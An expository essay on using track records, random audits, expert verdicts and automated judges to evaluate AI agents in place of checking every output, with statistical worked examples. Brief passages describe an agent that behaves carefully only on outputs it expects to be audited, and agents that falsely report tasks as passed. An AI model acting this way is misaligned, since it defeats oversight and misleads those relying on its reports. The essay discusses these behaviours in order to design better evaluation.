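# Track records as a substitute for checking each task an AI agent does

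## What a track record is and when it could replace checking

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task of many steps with little supervision and delivers a result, such as working code, a market analysis or a recommendation. The most direct way to decide whether to rely on that result is per-task verification, which means checking each output for correctness before using it. This is sometimes easy. For example, a user who asks for a script that sorts a file can run the script and look at the file. But much of the work that companies would like to give agents can't be tested this way when it is delivered. One alternative is to judge the agent, rather than each output, by its track record. A track record is the scored results of an agent's past tasks, used as evidence about its future ones.

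Checking often takes too much work. A reviewer must read most of a research field to know whether a survey of it has missed anything important, and by then she could have written the survey herself. Other work can't be checked yet because it concerns the future, such as a prediction that a company will be solvent next spring. A client may also lack the expertise for a check that a specialist would find easy, as most patients do with a diagnosis. Money can make up for missing expertise and, up to a point, pay for a lengthy check, but it can't reveal a future outcome today.

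Checking a piece of work is different from judging whoever produced it. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, draws this distinction for human experts. A layperson who gets conflicting advice can try to settle the issue herself, or she can try to find out how reliable each adviser is. If she settles the issue, she knows whether this particular claim is true, but studying an adviser shows her at best how often that adviser is wrong about claims of this kind. A track record gives an error rate for a kind of task without showing whether a particular item is one of the errors.

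### The supplier example

Suppose a manufacturer has an agent that writes 400 supplier assessments a month. Each one gives the probability that the supplier will miss a major delivery date within six months and a written recommendation, such as keeping the contract, building up stock or finding a second source. A purchasing expert needs four hours to check one assessment properly. Checking all 400 would take 1,600 hours a month, roughly the full working time of ten people. One person could check about 40 a month.

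The probability and the recommendation need different kinds of evidence. The firm can check the probability against an outcome, a later event that shows whether an output was right. Here, the outcome is whether the supplier misses the date. By the time the six months are up, the agent has written another 2,400 assessments. The recommendation has no outcome of its own. If the firm pays for a second source and the original supplier then delivers on time, the second source may still have been sensible insurance. A qualified person therefore has to judge the recommendation on its merits. Such a judgment of an output is called an expert verdict, and it is used when there is no outcome or the outcome hasn't arrived yet.

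Say the expert draws 40 assessments at random and finds two unsound recommendations. That is an error rate of 5%, so the best single guess is that 18 of the 360 she didn't read are also unsound, though the margin of error is wide because the sample is small. The record doesn't show which 18. The estimate is useful to a purchasing manager who can accept 18 weak recommendations scattered over 360 suppliers. But if one of those suppliers makes the only part that could stop the whole factory, its assessment is probably still worth the four hours it takes to check.

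### Goldman's argument

Philosophers studied this problem for human experts well before it arose for AI agents. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could be justified in trusting one of two experts who contradict each other, when the novice has no opinions of his own in the field to rely on. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. He suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence.

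His treatment of agreement is worth a detour, because asking a second AI model whether it agrees with the first is such a tempting shortcut. Let H be the disputed claim, and suppose experts X and Y both believe it. The weight of their joint belief as evidence is a likelihood ratio, the probability that both would believe H if it were true divided by the probability that both would believe it if it were false. This splits into two factors:

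[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when it is true, the right-hand factor equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence, however reliable Y is. For example, a guru's blind follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but adds no evidence once the guru has spoken. The same problem can apply to two language models that are less closely tied. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to check AI produces false confidence where the systems have correlated blind spots.

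Goldman argues that a novice can use an expert's track record even if he couldn't judge her statements when she made them, because whether he can assess a statement depends on his standpoint, which can change. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when the novice can't assess it and exoteric when the novice can, and the same statement can pass from one to the other. In his example, an ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130 was true, but an ordinary person standing there on that day can look up and see. If an expert keeps making statements that nobody around her can assess, and they keep turning out to be true once people can, a novice may infer that she has special information and a method for using it, without knowing what either consists of. That inference gives him a reason to trust her other statements, including those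 he still can't assess.

Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner may not know what will fix it but can tell when it runs again. Goldman adds that such successes are hard to attribute to luck, because many of the questions have a vast number of possible answers. For example, if only one of tens of thousands of medicines helps a patient, a doctor who picks it probably didn't guess.

The supplier example is less favourable here. Whether a supplier misses a date is close to a yes-or-no question, and if nine suppliers in ten deliver on time, an agent that knows nothing can be right nine times in ten by always predicting on-time delivery. Each delivery outcome therefore provides much less evidence than Goldman's cured patient. The recommendation would provide more evidence because it has many possible answers, but it has no outcome to compare it with.

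Nguyen (2020) points out in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that a forecast of rain tomorrow isn't esoteric when the forecaster makes it. Everyone understands it, but no one can verify it yet. So experts as well as novices may have to wait for outcomes. The purchasing expert has to wait to learn whether the supplier delivers, and she can learn things about the agent from a record of outcomes that she can't learn from four hours of careful reading.

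Goldman doesn't claim that the method always works. A juror, for instance, can't collect the track records of two rival expert witnesses. A firm that runs its own agent is better off because it can keep a dated record of every assessment and decide beforehand what will count as a miss. Goldman also thinks that once some experts have proved themselves, novices can use them to appraise others. Using an expert's verdict to judge an agent's work involves the same step. The manager relies on the purchasing expert's opinion of a recommendation because the expert's past results or training give her some reason to.

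### The sceptic's reply

All of this helps only if the statements that become checkable resemble those that never do. In Levy's example, new brake pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic knows how to fit brake pads, but poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing. A customer might compare notes with friends who use other mechanics, but their cars and driving habits differ. To account for those differences, she would need a large group of drivers assigned to mechanics at random.

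Levy also doubts that people can agree on what counts as a success. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, while other work finds that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. If experts can't settle this, he argues, a novice has little hope of scoring their predictions. I think this argument applies more to disputes between rival camps, some of which have a motive to obscure the evidence, than to a firm that can write down its own definition of a late delivery.

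Levy is writing there about public controversies, which a firm scoring its own supplier agent mostly avoids. The problem in the brake pad example is harder to avoid. If the agent warns that a supplier will be late and the firm moves the order elsewhere, the original supplier never makes the delivery, so nobody finds out whether the warning was right. The firm mostly sees outcomes for suppliers the agent thought safe. An agent might also be good at spotting unreliable suppliers but bad at recommending what to do about them. A good record of predicting deliveries would then make its recommendations look better than they are.

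Success in one field may be evidence of ability in another. A half-joking blog post, *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), takes this idea to an extreme by suggesting that readers find the economists who believed in an early settlement of the Americas when that view was unpopular and follow their investment advice, since they have shown they can pick out the truth from competing claims. Few people would do this, but the underlying idea that general reasoning ability exists isn't silly. Nguyen links fields more cautiously. Outsiders can't assess particle physics, but they can see that nuclear reactors run, and the engineers who build them depend on the physicists. He calls a field a cognitive island if it has neither a test that outsiders can understand nor a link to a field that has one, and a novice can't judge a track record there at all. Supplier recommendations are probably not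 an island, because outsiders can see whether the purchasing experts' factories kept running.

### Two positions on AI work

The Effective Altruism Forum post *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (Gooen, 2025) argues that later outcomes and indirect tests are good enough for evaluating AI systems that do high-level strategic analysis, which depends heavily on judgment. Gooen proposes testing the systems' forecasts, their predictions of what particular experts would conclude after deliberation, and their play in strategy games such as Civilization 5, along with weaker checks such as internal consistency. He observes that human intellectuals are no easier to verify. He presents these as early thoughts, with harder data to come later, and the tests he lists don't show how much skill at Civilization has to do with advice about suppliers.

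A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay *6 potential misconceptions about AI intellectuals* suggests an ingenious way to judge a strategy when events won't show whether it was good. An AI or a person recommends the strategy today, and forecasting systems predict the grade that the most trusted AI evaluator available in ten years will give it. But nobody would know for ten years whether the predicted grades were any good, which is too late for the manager, who has contracts to sign this month.

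The other position is that verification is the scarce resource that limits what anyone can get out of AI. Catalini and colleagues model this with two cost curves. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while human time and slow feedback keep the cost to verify it high. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify falls into what they call the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms have private reasons to deploy it unchecked and hidden errors accumulate. Their model is theoretical, but it fits the pattern they describe in early adoption, which clustered around chat, images and short pieces of code that a person can check in seconds. Executives describe the same problem. Oreskovic (2026), in *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work*, quotes Gregor Stewart of the security company SentinelOne on having "so much work to audit, that you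 can't truly be accountable".

These positions are closer than they sound. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray's account of the Catalini paper notes that when verification is scarce, records of how systems behave become more valuable, especially records of where they fail. The two sides disagree about how much a few careful verdicts reveal about the remaining work. If 40 verdicts are good evidence about the other 360 assessments, the firm needs an average of 24 minutes of expert time per assessment instead of four hours. If they aren't, the firm has used 160 hours of expert time to learn about only 40 suppliers.

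### What a substitute must meet

The verdicts have to be representative of the work the firm wants to rely on. If the manager sends the expert only the assessments that look odd, the error rate will probably come out too high, and if the agent's vendor picks the samples, it will come out too low. Huang's *Track Records* mentions similar distortions in science, where a brilliant scientist who takes on only very hard questions can have a worse record than a mediocre colleague. The usual remedy is to select samples at random. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment in which forecasters predicted what a researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would conclude about various historical claims, and the organisers drew a random subset for her to evaluate. They could set the sampling rate as low as they liked, so her time was not a bottleneck, but a very low rate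 produces a very short record.

A track record also needs enough verdicts. Huang simulated a community whose members estimate the bias of a coin. Each member tosses the coin herself and can see everyone's predictions, which are scored correctly. When members relied on the best records from the start, the community became less accurate than one whose members used only their own tosses, because some early leaders had been lucky and their errors spread. When members waited until the 51st round to consult the records, accuracy improved greatly. Errors can't spread this way in a firm with a single agent, but the firm can just as easily mistake a lucky first month for skill.

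The record must also transfer to the new work. Transfer is the degree to which performance on scored tasks predicts performance on new, unscored ones. This is the condition in doubt in the brake pads example. A record on European metal suppliers may be little help in predicting performance on Asian chip makers, as may a record on delivery dates in predicting the quality of recommendations.

Finally, the agent has to behave the same way whether or not its work is being scored. If it could tell which 40 assessments the expert was going to read, it could do those carefully and the other 360 carelessly, and its record would still look excellent. The firm can make this harder by drawing the 40 only after the agent has submitted all 400.

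## Collecting outcomes and expert verdicts on past work

To build a track record, the manufacturer should keep a log of all 400 of the month's supplier assessments as delivered, with the date, the agent's version, the documents it had and the steps it took. Someone should also record what the purchasing manager did with each assessment, because delivery data are hard to interpret without knowing which orders the firm moved. The log should include work that the firm rejected or sent back. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with omitting failures. A developer can submit many AI-written papers to a conference and announce only the acceptances, so an acceptance is weak evidence of how often the system produces good research.

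Someone can use the saved steps to recheck a grade. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* for 108 professional tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks with automatic grading. They re-ran the grading code on the saved outputs, looked for a computation behind each answer, compared the agent's claim of success with what had happened, and repeated the tasks five times. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four checks. Some passes scored zero when the benchmark's own grader ran again on the same files.

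Once the month's assessments are in, the firm numbers them and uses a random number generator to pick which ones the expert will read. This is called a random audit, and the agent can't predict which assessments will be checked. The expert has to read every assessment selected. If she swaps a 60-page assessment for a short one, the sample is no longer random, and long assessments may well contain more mistakes.

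### Sampling important work more heavily

If 40 of the 400 assessments concern suppliers that could stop the factory, a random draw of 40 will include only about four of them, too few to learn much about the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. The firm can sample these assessments more heavily, as long as it knows each assessment's chance of selection and corrects for it afterwards.

Suppose the expert reads 20 of the 40 critical assessments and 20 of the 360 ordinary ones. She finds four unsound recommendations in the critical group and one in the ordinary group. Five out of 40 is 12.5%, which is too high for the whole month's work because critical assessments make up half of her sample but only a tenth of the total. Weighting each verdict by the inverse of its selection probability corrects this. Each critical assessment she read had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so it counts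 as two, and each ordinary one had a 1 in 18 chance, so it counts as 18.

| Group | Assessments | Read | Found unsound | Weight | Estimated unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 40 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Ordinary | 360 | 20 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 400 | 40 | 5 | | 26 |

The estimate is 26 out of 400, or 6.5%. It depends heavily on the single ordinary assessment that the expert marked unsound. If she had marked none of the ordinary assessments unsound, the estimate would have been 2%, and if she had marked two, 11%. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is about 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 3.9 for a plain random sample of 40. The firm probably made a good trade by giving up some precision about the whole month's work to learn more about the suppliers that matter most.

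The weights work only if every assessment had some chance of being selected. If the manager exempts the Italian suppliers because he knows them personally, no weighting can make the estimate account for them.

### Blind graders and a fixed question

The expert should see the assessment, the information the agent had when writing it, and little else. She shouldn't see anyone else's grade. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether the products that language models recommend exist in the seller's catalogue, used an automated judge, a model that grades outputs but makes errors of its own. People labelled some of the same items to measure the judge's accuracy, but the labelling form showed them the judge's verdict, which biased their labels towards it, as acknowledged in the paper. As a result, the judge may look more accurate than it is.

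Hiding the author is harder, since an agent's prose is often easy to recognise. Its tone can also influence the grade. Sediqin and colleagues cite earlier work in which model judges tried to detect false claims that a task was finished. The judges relied heavily on confident language, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human experts may do better, but a firm would be unwise to assume so.

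The firm should settle on the grading question before anyone gives a verdict. "Is this a good recommendation?" lets each grader choose her own standard, which may drift over the year. A better question would be "Given what we knew that day, would you have let this recommendation go ahead unchanged?" The firm should also define a late delivery in advance, including how many days count as late and whether they are measured from the original date or a renegotiated one.

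An evaluation of Kosmos, an AI system that analyses data and scientific literature for up to 12 hours and then writes reports, shows how much the wording and sorting matter. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) sorted 102 statements from three reports by whether they came from data analysis, the literature or an interpretation combining the two. Expert scientists marked a statement "supported" if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in published work, and "refuted" if they got a different result. They didn't receive the code or papers Kosmos had cited, which kept its reasoning from influencing theirs.

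The scientists found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The rate was 85.5% for data analysis, 82.1% for literature and 57.9% for interpretation (consistent with 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19). The overall rate depends on the mix of statement types. It would be about 72% for a report split evenly between data analysis and interpretation, even if Kosmos's accuracy on each type stayed the same. Supplier recommendations are closer to interpretation than to data analysis, so a firm that pooled them with simple factual statements would overestimate the recommendations' accuracy.

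The design has some weaknesses as a track record. The team, led by people at the company that built Kosmos, chose three reports it considered representative instead of drawing them at random, and statements from the same report can share a mistake. If a grader answered "unsure" because a statement was malformed or incomplete, the team clarified it and asked again, but a user would have received the original version. Graders were also not asked whether an analysis was worth doing. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge this and note that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

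### When the outcome never arrives

The missing outcomes for suppliers that the firm drops on the agent's advice are an example of the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies it in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases him. Judges don't release people at random, so released defendants differ from detained ones, sometimes in ways that no file records.

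*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made very small loans, which D'Amour advised as a graduate student. When a loan officer had approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, the repayment data showed whether the borrower defaulted, but when the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment data.

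Suppose the agent warns about 50 of the 400 suppliers and the firm moves all 50 orders. Of the other 350 suppliers, 14 deliver late. The agent was right about 336 of the 350 cases that the firm can see, or 96%. Its 50 warnings may all have been right or all wrong, so its accuracy over the whole month is between 84% and 96.5%. More data of the same kind won't narrow this range. The missing cases also matter most, since the firm bought the agent for its warnings.

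One remedy is for the firm to ignore some warnings and keep its orders with 10 of the 50 suppliers, chosen at random. If four of the 10 deliver late, the best estimate is that 20 of the 50 warnings were right, since each supplier in the sample represents five. The agent's estimated accuracy is then 356 out of 400, or 89%. The experiment would result in four late deliveries, and the estimate would still have a wide margin of error. No sensible manager would try this with a part whose late delivery could stop the factory, so warnings about critical suppliers are likely to remain untested.

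Differences between managers can provide some of the missing outcomes without an experiment. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which starts with the most lenient decision-makers because they leave the most outcomes visible. From the defendants a lenient judge released, an algorithm picks those it would have detained, until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The researchers can then compare the algorithm's failure rate with the stricter judge's. A manager who rarely acts on warnings would be just as useful to the supplier firm, provided the firm doesn't give him only the easy suppliers.

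D'Amour's article comments on a study by Ben-Michael and co-authors that compares people deciding alone with people who have AI assistance. If the researchers assign the assistance at random, they can work out exactly how much it changes the quality of the decisions, even though some outcomes are missing. For an AI system deciding alone, they can only give a range, which data from both groups narrow. These results assume that each outcome depends only on the decision in that case, which may not hold in purchasing. If the firm moves 50 orders to its remaining suppliers, it may overload them, and the resulting delays would count against an agent that had correctly called them reliable.

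*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that the standard corrections for a biased sample often fail on this problem, even when the decision-makers used no hidden information. One likely reason, as with the Italian suppliers, is that if the firm always drops a certain kind of supplier, there are no outcomes for that kind to reweight. The paper proposes filling some of the gaps with decisions that experts consistently agree on. A firm could count a warning as correct if all its purchasing experts would have dropped the supplier. But if the experts all share an unfounded distrust of small suppliers, the agent gets credit for warnings that reflect the same distrust.

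Other outcomes are missing because the event that would have decided them never happens. A supplier may merge with a competitor, or the firm may cancel the order for unrelated reasons. Leaving such cases out can be risky. A supplier that is running late has a good reason to ask for a new date, so excluding every renegotiated order would remove many of the late deliveries. It's safer to decide in advance how to score such cases, and to report how much the error rate would change if all the excluded cases had gone badly.

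Timing causes a similar bias. If a supplier misses a date in the second month, the agent's forecast can be scored at once, but if the supplier never misses one, the forecast can't be scored until six months have passed. If the firm scores only the cases resolved by the end of month two, all of them will be late deliveries, and an agent that gave most suppliers a low risk will score badly. When agents do projects of different lengths, early results make them look too good, because the short and easy projects often finish first. The simple fix is to wait until every forecast in a month's batch can be scored, but that takes six months here, and by then the firm may have replaced the agent with a newer version.

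### What an expert verdict measures

Even a complete set of outcomes doesn't show whether the agent's advice was good, since a second source can be sensible insurance even if the firm never needs it. People find this hard to keep in mind. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including how each turned out. The students rated the thinking as better when the result was good, even though they knew they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Those who were asked felt that the outcome shouldn't count.

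The expert should therefore grade a recommendation before its outcome is known, or without being shown the outcome. The outcomes are still worth collecting. One late delivery is weak evidence against a recommendation, but if the suppliers that the agent advised keeping are late twice as often as the rest, either the advice or the expert's approval of it was probably wrong.

Experts also disagree with each other. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate language models on executive decisions, warns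 that another batch of evaluators would have produced different numbers. The original experts may also be unavailable when a new model comes out. If a firm changes its purchasing expert in June, the agent's record could therefore improve or worsen even though the agent hasn't changed. If both experts grade some of the same assessments, the firm can at least measure how differently they grade.

Persuasion is harder to measure. An expert who spends four hours reading the agent's argument sees mostly evidence that the agent selected. She can judge the argument better if she works out her own recommendation first, but this takes even longer.

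Kirgis and colleagues had an agent's work judged by experts who had already studied the same questions. They gave the agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, then asked the papers' authors to review its answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The authors had spent months on these questions, and the agent couldn't look up their findings online. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional computing credits.

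The papers received a 2 and a 1 on the conference's scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agent handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but it dropped promising hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Before the results were in, twelve collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

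The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Either bias could matter a lot for a borderline paper, but is unlikely to explain scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 from reviewers who rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The small number of papers is a bigger limitation. Each review took days, so the study provides strong evidence about two papers but weak evidence about how often the agent would fail across a whole field.

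### Correcting for a grader's known errors

A firm can make some allowance for a grader's mistakes if it knows how often they happen. Two rates matter. Sensitivity is the share of sound outputs that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of unsound outputs that the grader rejects. If T is the true share of sound work, the share that the grader accepts is

observed rate = sensitivity × T + (1 − specificity) × (1 − T)

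Rogan and Gladen (1978) solved this equation for T to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a junior buyer grades all 400 assessments and accepts 80% of them, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The true share of sound assessments is then (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. That is about 308 sound assessments, of which she accepts 292. She also accepts 28 of the 92 unsound ones, for a total of 320, or 80% of the 400.

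The correction is small only because her two kinds of error nearly cancel at this level of quality. If just 40% of the work were sound, she would still accept 56% of it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overestimates the share of sound work when the true share is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity) and underestimates it above that point. For the junior buyer, this point is about 86%. Her errors also shrink differences between agents to 0.65 of their true size, so a true gap of 20 points looks like 13 to her.

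Measuring the two rates requires better verdicts on some of the same items. Suppose a panel of senior experts re-grades 40 randomly chosen assessments and finds 30 sound and 10 unsound, and the junior buyer had rejected seven of the unsound ones. Her specificity of 0.70 then rests on 10 assessments. If she had rejected one more of those 10, the corrected estimate would be 80%, and with one fewer it would be about 73%. The formula in Lee and colleagues' paper gives a standard error of about 7.6 points for this example. The panel's 40 verdicts alone would give an estimate of 75% with a standard error of about 6.8 points, so adding the 400 junior grades makes the estimate slightly less precise. The junior grades become useful when the panel has already measured her error rates on many earlier assessments, because the standard error falls to about 3 points when those rates are known.

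An automated judge can replace the junior buyer in this calculation, as it has in recent studies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automated classifier to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. In a hand-checked set, the classifier correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study applied those rates to 65,704 pairs, and lists as a limitation the assumption that the classifier is equally accurate across all of them.

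The correction can also fail completely. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three human-labelled examples of recommendations outside the catalogue for one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined agents that handle customer transactions. In one batch, the automated judge reported no defects while human reviewers confirmed 23, and no formula can recover defects from a judge that never reports any. Even when a weak grader does report defects, the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is then a small number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes the estimate unstable.

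Kirgis and colleagues ran into a more basic problem, because both papers in their study were bad. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Estimating a reviewer's sensitivity requires giving it some good work to grade.

### Combining expert verdicts with an automated judge

Instead of estimating the judge's two error rates separately, the firm can have the judge grade all 400 assessments and the expert grade a random sample, then measure how far the judge's acceptance rate exceeds hers in that sample. Subtracting this gap from the judge's overall rate gives an unbiased estimate of the expert's acceptance rate for all 400, even if the judge is poor. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach for machine-learning predictions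 in general and traces its simplest form to the difference estimator in survey sampling. A separate study, *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), found that the approach's confidence intervals contain the true value as often as they should, unlike those of an earlier method.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the 400 assessments. In a random sample of 40, it accepts 37 and the expert accepts 32. The gap is 5 out of 40, or 12.5 percentage points, and subtracting it from 90% gives an estimate of 77.5%. The expert's verdicts alone would give 80%. The two estimates differ because the judge accepted 92.5% of the sample but only 90% of the full set, which suggests that the work in the sample was slightly better than average.

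For a sample of n and a full set of N, the standard error is

√(variance of the gap / n + variance of the judge's grades / N)

The gap for a single assessment is 1 if the judge accepts it and the expert rejects it, −1 if they disagree the other way, and 0 if they agree. Its variance depends on more than the two totals. Suppose first that the expert accepts nothing that the judge rejects, so they disagree on just five assessments. The variance of the gap is then about 0.109, and the standard error is √(0.109/40 + 0.09/400), or about 5.4 points. The expert's 40 verdicts alone would have a standard error of 6.3 points. She would need to grade about 54 assessments to match the combined estimate, so the judge saves 14 assessments, or 56 hours of her time. (The formula treats the sample and the full set as separate draws from the same stream of work, so these figures are approximate.)

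If the expert instead accepted two of the three assessments in the sample that the judge rejected, and rejected seven that it accepted, the judge's total would still be 37 and the expert's 32. The estimate would still be 77.5%, but they would disagree on nine assessments, and the standard error would rise to 7.4 points. The firm would have got a more precise estimate from the expert's verdicts alone. The method saves expert time when the gap between the judge's and the expert's verdicts varies less across assessments than the expert's verdicts do, by enough to outweigh the small uncertainty in the judge's overall rate.

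This condition is hard to meet when the agent is good. If 95% of its recommendations are sound, the expert's verdicts hardly vary, and a judge that disagrees with her on 10% of assessments adds more noise than information.

A later version called PPI++ reduces this risk by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = expert's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

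With λ = 1 the formula gives the 77.5% above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the expert's. It is about 0.8 in the case with five disagreements and about 0.13 in the case with nine, which brings the second estimate close to the expert's 80%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples, the best λ makes the estimate as precise as any method that relies on the random sample without further assumptions. They also find that even the untuned version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

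Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan and Gladen's formula, because it can still work when the graded sample comes from a different batch. Suppose the firm measured an automated judge in spring and found the same error rates as the junior buyer's, when 77% of the work was sound and the judge accepted 80%. By autumn, only 50% of the work is sound and the judge accepts 62.5%. Subtracting spring's three-point gap would give about 59%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 50% using the sensitivity and specificity from spring, but only if the judge's error rates have stayed the same. If the autumn agent is new and writes more convincingly, the judge may miss more of its mistakes, which would make the formula's estimate wrong too. Grading a fresh random sample each month avoids this problem but takes more expert time.

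The basic versions of these methods also need a fixed sampling plan. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on AI evaluation assumes such a plan, though newer extensions allow the choice of items to depend on earlier results. If the expert finds a bad assessment of a Polish supplier and then reads all the Polish ones, the simple calculation is no longer valid.

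The expert's verdict is still the standard. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a way to calculate how many human labels an evaluation needs alongside automated ratings. It suggests that automated ratings might replace human ones in low-stakes settings where the quality being judged is well defined, but it keeps experts as the reference for work that involves value judgments, such as safety assessment. Deciding whether a supplier is worth the risk is also at least partly a value judgment.

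A firm may benefit from a judge without using a statistical correction. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using automatic scores to organise a simple human sample, then adding corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile. In the example above, the expert could read 10 of the 40 assessments the judge rejected and 30 of the 360 it accepted. Each verdict would then count for four assessments in the rejected group and 12 in the accepted group.

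## Turning verdicts into a score: accuracy, calibration and difficulty

The firm can score the agent's recommendations by the share the expert finds sound. The agent's delivery forecasts are harder to score because they are probabilities, and a single delivery can't prove a forecast of 30% right or wrong.

Suppose 30 of 100 suppliers delivered late. If the firm treats every forecast above 50% as a prediction of late delivery and the rest as predictions of on-time delivery, then counts the correct ones, an agent can get 70 right by never going above 50%. The count also treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%.

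The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, uses the probability itself. For each forecast, it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability that the supplier will be late and o is 1 if the supplier was late and 0 if it wasn't. The firm averages this over all forecasts, and lower is better. An agent that always says 50% scores 0.25.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. It is more sensitive to extreme errors than the Brier score, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. If a supplier is late after a forecast of 10%, the Brier score is 0.81 and the logarithmic score is −2.3. After a forecast of 1%, the scores are 0.98 and −4.6. After a forecast of 0%, the Brier score is 1 and the logarithmic score is minus infinity, so one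 such mistake ruins the whole record. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of users of a public forecasting site, chose the Brier score partly for this reason. Forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% were fairly common on the site, and no way of adjusting them was clearly best.

### Why honest reporting gives the best expected score

Suppose an agent believes that a supplier will be late with probability q and reports p. The Brier score it should expect is

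q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent's report has no effect on q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. The agent therefore gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper.

Some sensible-looking scores aren't. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, work through the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), which is a straight line in p, so the best report is always 0% or 100% unless q is exactly one half. An agent that believes 30% would expect a distance of 0.42 if it said so and only 0.30 if it said 0%. A firm that used this score would be rewarding the agent for false certainty. (The argument assumes that the agent tries to get the best expected score, which is a separate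 question.)

### Calibration and discrimination

Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 that the average Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

To calculate them, the firm groups the suppliers by the forecast they received. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of its suppliers that were late. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's late share and the overall late share. Both averages weight each group by its number of suppliers. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall late share times the overall on-time share, regardless of the forecasts. With 30% of suppliers late, it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

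Here are three agents that assessed the same 100 suppliers:

| Agent | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for all 100 (30 late) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 10% for 60 (6 late), 60% for 40 (24 late) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| C | 0% for the same 60, 90% for the same 40 | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.192 |

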